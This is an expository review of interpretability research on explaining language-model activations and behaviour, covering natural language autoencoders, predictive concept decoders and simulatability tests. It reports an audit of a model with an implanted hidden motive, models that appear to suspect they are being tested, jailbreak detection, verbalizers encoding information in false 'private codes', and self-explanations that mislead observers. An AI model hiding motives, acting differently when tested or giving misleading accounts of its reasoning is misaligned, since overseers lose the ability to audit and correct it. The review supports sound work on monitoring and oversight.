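Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks where they knew something the activation should contain, such as a user's occupation that the text implied. Results improved over training on all five, though sometimes only slightly (from 83% to 86% on one classification task). The NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest reconstruction score of the three but did best on four of the tasks. This is a first sign that a higher score need not mean a more useful explanation, though the target models differ too much for a clean comparison. The researchers note that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the tasks are useful mainly for comparing NLAs with each other.

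The text seems to convey information through its ordinary meaning. Paraphrasing it, translating it into French or shuffling its bullet points lowered the reconstruction score only a little. If the two parts had relied on a code hidden in the exact wording, these changes should have lowered the score much more.

However, many of the individual claims were false. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer might name a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually made reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

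The researchers also tested explanations by editing them. A prompt gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the explanation at the end of that line mentioned a planned rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activation. With a strong enough push, the model stopped ending the next line with "rabbit", and about half the time it rhymed with the new plan. But adding a "mouse" direction might produce a mouse even in a model that had planned nothing. A second experiment is less open to this objection. The model had been asked for an odd number but told that even ones earned a reward, and it usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers more common, although the edit named no number. (The model's behaviour in this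 set-up was fragile, and the experiment did not replicate on the public version.)

One audit finding has better support because evidence from outside the NLA confirmed it. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The NLA's explanations kept mentioning that language long before the model used it, often before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

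Some claims cannot be confirmed this way. NLA explanations suggested that Claude suspected a test on 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Nobody can observe the suspicion, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measurement changed as expected. It fell or stayed level when they made test prompts more realistic. It rose when they pushed the model's activations towards the idea of being tested, and fell when they pushed them away from it. They conclude only that the measurement and the suspicion move together, and warn against reading 26% as a probability.

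Anthropic also had an AI agent audit a model with an implanted hidden motive. Without access to the training data, the agent found the motive in 12–15% of runs with an NLA and in less than 3% without one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading explanations for themes and confirming them by other methods. They also note that the verbalizer, itself a language model, could infer something that the activation does not contain, and that some information may be impossible to put into words. They add that the choice of layer matters, since explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer of the audited model did not mention the hidden motive. Finally, an NLA generates hundreds of tokens about each activation, so covering a transcript of more than about ten thousand tokens is impractical.

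### Predicting what comes next from sixteen concepts

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce replaced reconstruction with prediction. Their encoder has a dictionary of 32,768 concepts, each a direction that an activation can point in. For each token, it measures how strongly the activation a expresses every concept, keeps the 16 strongest and sets the rest to zero:

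a′ = W₂ · TopK(W₁a + b)

W₁, W₂ and b are learned numbers. The decoder, a lightly modified copy of the target model, receives a′ and a question in English, but not a itself. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it has to select concepts that are useful for many different questions.

Most of the training needs no labels. The researchers cut web text into pieces of 48 tokens and had the target model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, read the first 32. The decoder gets the concepts for tokens 17 to 32 and has to predict the last 16 tokens, s₁ to s₁₆. Its loss is

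−Σₜ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, concepts)

The decoder is therefore predicting what a person wrote, and learns about the target model only indirectly. Training it to match the target model's own predictions worked slightly worse. In a final stage, with the encoder frozen, the decoder learned to answer questions about what the target model assumes about a user, such as their marital status. The labels came from conversations in which the model's answers to several questions revealed the same assumption.

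On two attributes held out of training, gender and age, the system did about as well as LatentQA, which uses the same kind of decoder but gives it the full activations. That required at least 36 million tokens of training text. Other tests looked for things that the model would not report about itself:

- **Jailbreaks:** These prompts trick a model into giving dangerous instructions. When the request was disguised as a dream, the decoder mentioned the harmful action 50% of the time, and every other method was below 30%. For a trick that spreads the request over three characters, lifting the limit of 16 concepts more than tripled the decoder's success, so the encoder had been discarding useful information.
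- **Secret hints:** The model got a question about prime numbers together with a secret answer. Asked later about shortcuts, it tended to invent a clever trick, whereas the decoders tended to mention the hint. The version without the concept limit did best and LatentQA came a close second.
- **Injected concepts:** The researchers pushed the activations towards a concept such as "oceans". The decoder named the concept much more often than LatentQA or the model itself did.

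These results are encouraging but not conclusive. In the hint test, the model relied on the hint whenever the prompt contained one, so a decoder that only detected the hint would score just as well. In the jailbreak test, the researchers tried three wordings of the question and kept the best one for each method and type of jailbreak.

Huang and colleagues scored the concepts' interpretability in much the same way as Bills and colleagues scored neurons. More training text generally helped, but the scores began to level off at around 100 million tokens. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a similar dictionary by reconstructing activations, overtook these scores when allowed 50 active concepts. Scores for variants trained to preserve the model's predictions also levelled off. The researchers suspect that predicting text may be too easy a task to keep improving the concepts.

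People can use the list of concepts to examine the decoder's surprising answers. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually mentioned the user's safety, but the decoder gave legal liability as the reason about half the time. A concept related to law and responsibility was among the most active in 48 of 50 refusals. This only weakly supports the decoder's answer, because the concept's description also covers full stops and references to future events, and the decoder bases its answers on these same concepts. There is stronger support for the decoder's answer that Llama was thinking about dates when it wrongly judged 9.11 to be greater than 9.9, because earlier researchers had corrected such errors by suppressing neurons related to dates.

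### What runs and what people read

All three methods run something, but what runs is not always what people read.

| Method | What people read | What runs | What the result is compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron descriptions | A short description | GPT-4, using the description | The neuron's activity |
| NLA | A few paragraphs | The reconstructor, using those paragraphs | The activation |
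| Predictive concept decoder | Labels for the concepts, and answers to questions | The decoder, using the concepts' numerical strengths | The text that follows, or the target model's assumptions |

In an NLA, the reconstructor's input is the same text a person reads, though the two may interpret it differently. The labels in a predictive concept decoder, like those of transcoder features, are not used in the computation, so a label can be wrong without affecting any answer. The decoder's answers are in plain English, and some can be compared with what the target model does.

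An accurate reconstruction of an activation may not be enough to predict the model's behaviour. Suppose an NLA for the bank's network always recovers the internal unit's value. The network approves the loan whenever the value is 1. When the value is 0, it approves three of the six rows and rejects the other three, because the guarantor affects the output without passing through that unit. Someone who knows only this value can predict at most five of the eight decisions, no better than guessing "approve" every time. Conversely, a decoder can predict behaviour correctly from clues in the prompt that the target model never used.

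### A false story with a good score

A false explanation can still allow accurate reconstruction in two ways. First, the bank's verbalizer could add a false detail to a correct explanation, writing "income is sufficient for the debt, and the applicant is a dentist" whenever the unit is on. The reconstructor can ignore the claim about the dentist and still return 1. Second, the verbalizer could write "the applicant has a dog" when the unit is on and "the applicant has a cat" when it is off. After enough joint training, the reconstructor would map "dog" to 1 and "cat" to 0, and the FVE would be perfect.

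Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found both in a small model trained on made-up stories. In one story, Mia is in the forest with a compass. At a fixed point, before Mia juggles and finds a bead, Dingeto took the model's activation. The verbalizer explained it as a story about Mia at the market with a mirror, who goes on to paint and finds a shell. The reconstruction score was 0.94, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto then changed one claim at a time and measured how far the score fell:

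| Claim | True? | Fall in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| The character is Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| Mia is at the market | No, in the forest | 0.10 |
| Mia carries a mirror | No, a compass | 0.11 |
| Mia goes on to paint | No, to juggle | 0.14 |
| Mia finds a shell | No, a bead | 0.00 |

The reconstructor did not rely on the word "shell", just as it did not rely on "dentist". It did rely on "market", "mirror" and "painting", so these false words carried information, as "dog" and "cat" did. Dingeto calls such wording a private code, and it appeared in all five runs with standard training. A reconstructor trained separately from the verbalizer mostly did not depend on the coded words but still depended on true claims, which suggests that the codes were conventions between the verbalizer and the original reconstructor.

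Dingeto also audited a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, by changing 1,517 specific claims in its explanations. The explanations scored 0.84 on average, and changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 in only about 2% of cases. The method probably undercounts the claims that matter, since in a control it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. In a clearer test, paraphrased explanations still scored 0.75, while explanations with their content words masked scored 0.04. The score seems to depend mostly on the general subject, which an explanation can get right while inventing the details. Many of the details may not be in the activation, because simple classifiers recovered specific facts from it only about a third as well as the general subject.

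The private codes may be mostly a feature of the small model. The paraphrasing results for both Claude and Qwen count against a code that depends on exact wording. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) also gave the Qwen explanations to a reconstructor from another family of NLAs. That reconstructor did no worse than the original at telling true accounts from false ones. For Gemma-3-12B, the original reconstructor had an advantage on some tests, so private conventions are not limited to the small model.

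An NLA's claims also depend on the descriptions it first learns from. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which one NLA was trained on deliberately implausible descriptions in the first stage. It reached nearly the same reconstruction score as a standard NLA, although only about a tenth as many of its claims were plausible. Reinforcement learning evidently produced a good score without requiring true statements.

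### Identifying an activation without describing it

Denamganaï proves that no improvement in the reconstruction score can rule this problem out. Suppose somebody swaps the words "high" and "low" in every explanation and has the reconstructor swap them back before reading. Every reconstruction score stays the same, but a person reads that an applicant with low debt has high debt. Starting from English summaries makes such a swap unlikely in practice, but showing that it has not happened requires evidence other than the score.

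Denamganaï therefore tested what a reader can learn. For 96 conversations with Qwen and 93 with Gemma, a language model wrote a true account of the conversation and then several false ones that changed a detail or two, such as "trademark" to "copyright". A judge, also a language model, had to pick the true account. The results are gains, where 0% means no better than with shuffled evidence and 100% means a perfect ranking:

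| What the judge read | Gain for Qwen | Gain for Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| NLA explanation | 12% | about 25% |
| Conversation | 92–100% for both models | 92–100% for both models |

Recognising which conversation an account came from was much easier, with gains of 58–74% for Qwen. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the same distinction in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A text may contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly.

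The lineups test for details that anyone could look up in the conversation, which is where an NLA is least useful. Denamganaï also used NLA explanations to check whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which can't be determined from the conversation. A simple classifier could find this information in the activation, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little about its influence.

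### Rewarding true claims

One reply is that NLAs can reveal information that is hard to get by other means. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to guess when a book was written, how old a blogger was and what an essay writer's native language was. For almost all of 32 question wordings, the model was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the original text. It apparently had information about the writers that it didn't use when answering from the text, although the verbalizer could have made some of the inferences itself.

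Another reply is to reward accurate claims and penalise false ones. Bazzani and Mossing did this in a short final training phase, using a language model to check each explanation against the text and likely continuations of it. This substantially improved accuracy. When they applied the reward throughout training instead, the verbalizer became vague and hedged its claims, which is an easy way to avoid errors. A bigger limitation is that the judge ignored claims it couldn't check, including any about the explained model's internal state. Auditors mostly want to know about that state, and making the checkable claims more accurate doesn't guarantee that claims about it improve.

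The same study suggests that better reconstruction does not always mean better explanations. All of its measures improved during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but explanations became less likely to mention how the model had solved a mathematics problem or to reveal when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details more useful for rebuilding the activation replaced this information.

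Their NLAs also made no progress after those 100 rounds at detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing think that activations may contain little about what a model would have done otherwise. They point to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), where NLAs and several other methods did no better than the transcript alone at predicting the effects of changes to a prompt. Denamganaï's classifier suggests a different explanation, at least for hints, since it found the information that the NLAs failed to report. The two studies used different models, so both explanations could be right. (Whether explanations in words can predict behaviour is a broader problem, which includes models' explanations of their own answers.)

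### Training the model to be readable

Dingeto's own remedy is to change the target model. While the model trains, small linear classifiers read its activations and have to recover chosen facts, such as the place in a story or whether certain words occurred recently. The model then minimises

language-modelling loss + w × classifiers' loss

where w sets how much the classifiers count. Dingeto calls this decodability supervision, because it pushes the model to store the chosen facts where a simple classifier can find them. For the small story model, it hardly affected the ability to predict text. New verbalizers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared.

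The results were more modest for Pythia-160M, an ordinary but very small language model. When a verbalizer stated that a word had occurred, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 6% without the extra training. A newly trained classifier was better at checking these statements than the verbalizer was at making them. Given one true and one false statement, it ranked the true one higher 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. When an adversary replaced true words with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high, the edits removed about 87% of the usual penalty for a false word, but the classifier still ranked true statements higher 95% of the time.

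This provides something to check a description against, but only for facts chosen in advance. For words outside the chosen set, the extra training gave no advantage. The effect also faded within a few hundred steps of further training without the classifiers, and the method can't be applied to a finished model without retraining it.

Checking a decoder's description against the facts a model stores doesn't show whether the model uses those facts. When Dingeto altered a model's stored facts, its behaviour barely changed. Similarly, a bank could train its network to keep a readable record of each applicant's age. An auditor could then check every statement about age against that record without learning whether age affects any decision.

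## Can an explanation in words predict behaviour?

If a language model answers a question and explains its answer, an observer can test the explanation by using it to predict the model's answer to a related question, then asking the model that question. The explanation doesn't have to be a program, because the observer makes the prediction. The test is similar to checking whether age affects a bank's decisions by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in age.

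One correct prediction proves little, since the observer might have guessed it without the explanation. In the usual test, the observer therefore predicts first without the explanation and then with it, and only the improvement is credited to the explanation.

### How the test developed

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a version of counterfactual simulation in which people name a change to an input that would produce a desired output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead edited the input themselves and asked people to predict the model's new output. They measured people's accuracy before and after showing them explanations, and balanced the inputs between those the model got right and those it got wrong, so that people could not succeed just by knowing the true answer.

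"Evaluating Explainable AI" (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested five explanation methods on 32 trained undergraduates and found few clear benefits. LIME raised the students' accuracy at predicting the model's output by 11.3 percentage points on a table of census data. Explanations that compared an input with a similar known case raised it by 9.5 points on edited inputs. No other result was statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, about one should be significant by chance. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped.

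Explanations in words often reveal the output they are meant to explain. Someone who reads "this review is negative because the acting is wooden" can predict the model's output without learning much about the model. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a score that corrects for this. Asking the reader to predict the model's output on a different input avoids most of the problem.

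In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could use explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to predict the models' answers to related questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. In one real case, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country and bacon is pork. It then said that pork belly was not hard to find there.

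Chen and colleagues asked people to judge which answers, if any, each explanation implied. Precision was the share of implied answers that the model actually gave. On factual yes/no questions it was between 77% and 84%, depending on the model and the type of explanation. As a check, the researchers made models generate explanations for the answer they had not given, and precision fell to 38%. An explanation's precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found it. But the study did not measure how well people predicted without explanations, so it is unclear how much the explanations contributed to the roughly 80% precision.

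### Normalized Simulatability Gain

The researchers behind *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* included that comparison. They divide the improvement in accuracy by the largest improvement possible, and call the result Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, they remove a third of the observer's errors, and the NSG is 0.10/0.30, or one third. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative NSG means the observer would have done better without the explanations.

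Suppose the bank tells the applicant with I=1, L=1, G=0, "We approved your loan because your income is high and your debt is low." Six other kinds of applicant differ from this one in one or two answers. An observer who hasn't seen the explanation might expect the bank to approve all six, while one who takes the explanation literally would expect the bank to approve only those with both high income and low debt.

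| What changes | Loan model | Prediction without explanation | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | reject | approve | reject |
| Debt | reject | approve | reject |
| Guarantor | approve | approve | approve |
| Income and debt | reject | approve | reject |
| Income and guarantor | approve | approve | reject |
| Debt and guarantor | approve | approve | reject |

Accuracy rises from three in six to four in six, so the NSG is again one third. The explanation is true, but it leaves out that a guarantor would have been enough.

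### Results for 18 models

The study covered 18 language models from five families, tested around January 2026. Each model read a short description, chose between two answers and explained its choice. Six of the seven datasets were tables about people, with questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave. The seventh contained trolley problems, in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups.

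The researchers used 1,000 pairs of inputs from each dataset, or 7,000 in all. In the tabular datasets, each pair consisted of two existing records that differed in at most two features, which avoids the unrealistic combinations of features that made-up inputs can contain. Five language models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, acted as observers.

Explanations improved the average prediction for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. These five models show the range:

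| Model explained | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Larger Qwen 3 models gave more useful explanations, but there was no clear trend with size among the proprietary models. Letting GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason for longer made little difference. For the Qwen models, explanations written for the user helped more than the models' reasoning traces, which were about five times as long.

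The NSG varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the trolley problems, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions worse (−30.4%). On a separate set of questions about social stereotypes, the two models tested scored 9.4% and 2.9%. Explanations were therefore least useful on moral and social questions, where an auditor may especially want to know a model's reasons.

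Some prediction errors are unavoidable because a model can answer the same question differently when asked again. The researchers estimated the best possible score by asking two models the same questions many times. An observer who always knew the most likely answer would reach an NSG of 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The models' explanations reached about 35%, so inconsistency accounts for only part of the gap from 100%.

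### Would someone else's explanation do?

Any sensible remarks about heart disease might help an observer, whether or not they describe the model's reasoning. The researchers tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, even where the replacements came from stronger models:

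| Family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with outsiders' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a sales employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 gave her short time at the company as the main reason, and Sonnet gave her low pay for someone of her age and education. The researchers then asked about a similar employee who had a higher degree and had been there longer. GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Sonnet did not. All five observers predicted each model's new answer correctly when they used that model's own explanation, and incorrectly when they used the other model's.

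The researchers conclude that models have some access to their own reasoning that outsiders lack. The Gemma models had a small advantage even though they produce no written reasoning, so consulting such reasoning can't be the only explanation.

However, explanations written by other models achieved about nine tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit seems to come from information that another capable model could work out from the question and the answer. An NSG of 35% is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge, and the difference of a few points between the two columns is much better evidence. The explanations may still be true, since models that agree on an answer may well have similar reasons.

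Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found something similar with questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini predicted a model's answer to a second question about the same passage. Reading Llama 3 8B's step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama's answers and by an average of 18.2 points for other models' answers. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage never mentions an "Office of Eastern Medicine". That helps to predict the answer of any model that wouldn't invent a founding date for the office.

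Hong and Roth also turned feature attributions into words. For Llama, quoting the most influential sentence of the passage raised accuracy by 16.9 points, while quoting the most influential word lowered it by 0.3 points. Short justifications that Llama wrote after answering raised accuracy by only 3.2 points.

### When every observer is wrong

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls an explanation highly misleading if all five observers read it and still predict the wrong answer. This happened for 15.1% of the smallest Qwen model's explanations and for 5.8% to 8.8% of those from six proprietary models.

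In the most striking example, a trolley problem, a car can continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red light. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue, and explained that a car should not actively steer into people. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the two groups and changed nothing else, both models chose to swerve. This spared the women again, but it contradicted the models' stated principle, which would have spared the pedestrians in both cases.

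The models answered each version only once, so this pair alone can't show that sex was the reason. Repeating both questions many times would show whether the models prefer to spare women or choose inconsistently between two equally bad outcomes. Either way, the explanation poorly predicted what the models did next.

In an example about income, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, and gave her executive job as the main reason. It predicted the opposite for a Black, divorced woman whose details were otherwise the same, though its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both had changed, we can't tell from this pair which of them mattered. Across the income data, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. This suggests that the models had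 trouble describing complicated judgements and were not systematically hiding bias.

"Highly misleading" is too strong a label for some of these cases, because the observers might have been wrong without the explanation too. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, define actively harmful reasoning more strictly, as reasoning that leads an observer to predict wrongly when they would have predicted correctly from the model's answer alone.

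The test also gives no credit for some honest explanations. In a dilemma with five deaths either way, GPT-5.2 said it had chosen arbitrarily. If that was true, nobody could have used the explanation to predict the model's next choice. Checking the claim would require asking the same question repeatedly to see whether the answers vary.

### Which related inputs?

The bank's explanation had an NSG of one third over six related applicants. For the three who differ in only one answer, the explanation raises the observer's accuracy from one in three to three in three, an NSG of 1. For the three who differ in two answers, it lowers accuracy from two in three to one in three, an NSG of −1. The explanation and the observer are the same in both cases, so the scores differ only because of the choice of applicants.

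Distance matters for real models too. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that the NSG for Qwen 3 32B fell steadily when records could differ in up to three and then five features. This is reasonable, since an explanation of one case should be most informative about similar ones. But a score, like a local rule, then needs a statement of how far it applies.

Hase and Potts used the test as a training reward to teach models to write reasoning from which an observer could predict their other answers. The gains depended heavily on the type of question. Some prompts contained a cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, and the related input was the same question without the cue. Training raised the observer's score by about 35 points on these pairs, because the models learned to report when a cue had influenced them. On more varied pairs, such as a question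 about the "most" of something followed by one about the "least", the score rose by only about 2 points. The improvement also didn't extend to cues that argued against an answer. Learning to report one expected influence evidently does little to make the rest of a model's reasoning predictable.

Using only real records also makes it harder to tell whether an explanation has identified the real cause. When two features nearly always go together, few pairs differ in just one of them, so an explanation can credit the wrong feature and still predict well, as some surrogates do.

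The tasks are also simpler than most uses of language models. Every question in the 18-model study had two possible answers. Predictions of free text are harder to score, because many replies could fit the same explanation. The models also had no obvious reason to conceal anything, so the results may not apply to a model that is trying to hide its reasoning.

### Human observers

The strongest results all use language models as observers, and people seem to benefit less. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no follow-up questions. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700. That is an NSG of about 5%, which could easily be noise, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

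The participants' comments suggest why the gain was so small. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also answered the follow-up question, but not when the question introduced a condition they hadn't covered. Some people also abandoned a correct guess because of a plausible but irrelevant detail. An explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, so one participant reasoned that the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

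In the same study, explanations raised a weaker language-model observer's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15. On the questions that people also answered, a language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues had found closer agreement: on factual questions, GPT-4 matched people about as well as people matched each other. But their participants had to pass an exam and followed strict instructions about what counted as an implication. Results with language models probably overstate how much explanations help ordinary readers, but 28 people reading explanations from one older model is too little evidence to say by how much.

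### Whose errors are these?

If the observer is a fixed language model, the explanation and the observer together are runnable. But a person can read only the explanation, and the predictions also depend on the observer's own knowledge and mistakes.

In the 18-model study, when a model had kept its answer, observers without the explanation wrongly expected a change 17% to 39% of the time. Explanations cut this to 12% to 20%. Some of the NSG therefore comes from correcting observers' tendency to expect too many changes. Telling them to always expect the same answer would eliminate this type of error without explaining anything, although they would then miss every real change.

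The better observers, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, also improved less, by about 5 points compared with 11 or 12 for the other three. The difference remains after normalising, with an NSG that works out to slightly under a quarter for those two and about a third for the others.

In the loan example, an observer's background knowledge can change the score even though the bank's explanation and decisions stay the same. Someone who knows that a guarantor usually secures a loan could read the explanation and still expect approval for every applicant with a guarantor. This observer would predict all six related decisions correctly, for an NSG of 1, whereas the literal reader scored one third.

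Chen and colleagues describe the opposite problem. Suppose a model's explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks, but the model doesn't classify pigs as omnivores. A reader would expect it to answer that pigs can use chopsticks, and it would answer that they can't. The test would count this against the explanation, although the model applied its stated rule consistently and the reader was wrong about how it classifies pigs. A prediction score therefore depends on the reader as well as the explanation.

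Researchers can partly separate the effect of the text from the effect of the observer by keeping one fixed and changing the other. They can give the same observer a model's own explanation and then an outsider's, which isolates the effect of the text, or give the same explanations to different observers, which tests how much the observer matters. The five observers in the 18-model study agreed fairly well about which models had the most useful explanations (0.75 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement), but disagreed about how useful those explanations were.

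The ranking can change, however, with a very different kind of reader. In their study of Wikipedia questions, Hong and Roth had an observer read explanations while making predictions, and also trained a small student model on explanations. The two methods agreed most closely on step-by-step reasoning, but their agreement was weak or even negative for several kinds of feature attribution put into words.

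An observer might also ignore the explanation and answer the question itself. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), which uses NSG as one of its measures, instructs the observer in its prompt to predict the other model's behaviour rather than answer the question, but the observer may not fully comply. For their more varied questions, Hase and Potts instead select cases where the observer's own answer differs from the model's, so an observer that gave its own answer would predict wrongly.

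A company that publishes an NSG should therefore name the observer as well as the related inputs. If the observer was a language model, a customer can get equally good predictions by giving that model the explanation. A customer who reads the explanation without help may predict less accurately and still feel more confident.

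## How short can a complete runnable explanation be?

A one-paragraph written explanation may yield predictions only when a particular language model, with billions of weights, reads it. The length of an explanation therefore depends on what counts as part of it. An explanation that must be complete and work on its own has a minimum total length.

### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces it. A row of a million 7s has low complexity because one line of code can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity. It has no pattern to exploit, so the program has to contain more or less the whole record. For a model f, the program must take any input x and return f(x). Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, writes this as

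K(f) = min { |p| : U(p, x) = f(x) for every x }

where |p| is the length of program p, and U is a computer that can run any program.

The choice of programming language hardly matters for large models. Adding an interpreter lets a program written for one language run in another, so K(f) changes by at most roughly the length of the interpreter. For tiny models, such constants matter most. The readable rule "(I and L) or G" has 14 characters, or 112 bits at eight bits per character, which is fourteen times the length of the eight-bit output column it replaces in the loan table, 01010111.

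The larger the model, the more space a short rule can save. With 20 yes/no features there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible applications, so a full table of decisions takes 1,048,576 bits. Short programs can reproduce some of these tables but not most, because there are far more tables than short programs. Rao notes that at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 functions have programs of k bits or fewer. Therefore, fewer than one table in 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the table.

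Unlike a random table, a trained model usually has some pattern that training found. But no general method can compute K(f), the length of the shortest program that computes f, so an engineer who fails to find a short program can't conclude that none exists.

### Counting every part

*Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain* (2026) considers explanations that must take inputs, produce outputs and be checkable, all without access to the original model. It argues that such an explanation is a package, and that its length should include every part needed to use and check it. For a bank, the parts might be:

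| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Visible rule | "Approve if there is a guarantor" |
| Input and output adapters | Code that turns an application form into yes/no answers, and a 1 into "approve" |
| Decoder | A model that turns an activation into a statement the rule can use |
| Region selector | A test that decides which of several local rules applies |
| Corrections | "Except that I=1, L=1, G=0 is an approval" |
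| Certificate | Evidence that the package matches the recorded decisions |

The adapter needed to run a rule can be much larger than the rule itself. "Snow means wolf" is three words long, but applying it to a photograph requires a snow detector, which may be a neural network about as complicated as the original classifier. The Python programs that imitate attention heads are also longer than they look, because some call a trained parser and all need the rest of the network. Each local rule is short, but if each covers only a tiny region, a complete explanation needs a great many of them and a way to choose between them.

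The certificate is there because users may otherwise be unable to tell whether an explanation is "completely made-up", as *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* warns.

The main result of *Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain* is that any exact package of this kind can be turned into a simulator of the model's recorded behaviour, which is a finite set of inputs and outputs. The idea behind such a proof is short:

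1. Write a driver program that accepts any package and any input.
2. The driver runs the input adapter, uses the selector to find the right rule, applies that rule, checks the corrections and runs the output adapter.
3. If the package is exact, the result matches the recorded output for every recorded input.
4. The driver and the package together are therefore a program with the same behaviour, and they can't be shorter than the shortest such program.

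In symbols,

length(package) + c ≥ K(behaviour)

where c is the length of the driver, which is the same for every model. The driver never uses the certificate, so including one can only make the package longer.

This limit depends on the network's behaviour, not its size. A bank could train a network with a billion weights that computes "(I and L) or G", and that rule would still completely explain its decisions. The limit also concerns only outputs, so a package that meets it may still be unfaithful.

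The paper also reports large gaps, in experiments on a variety of models, between the length of the visible explanation and that of the full package. It recommends that researchers "report the whole ledger, not just the visible artifact". This is sensible even for people who don't need their explanations to stand alone, because the full ledger shows how much a short rule depends on other things.

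### Anything simpler is wrong somewhere

Rao proves a closely related result about explanations that leave parts out. Any explanation simpler than the model's behaviour must differ from the model on at least one input. To see why, suppose g is an explanation of f with K(g) < K(f). If g always gave the same output as f, they would be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f. K(f) would then be no greater than K(g), which contradicts K(g) < K(f).

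This resembles Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong, but it is more limited. An explanation can be far shorter than the network and still be exactly right, as long as it isn't shorter than the shortest program for what the network does. The proof also doesn't show how many inputs an explanation shorter than that gets wrong, which could be one in eight or a single input that no customer will ever submit.

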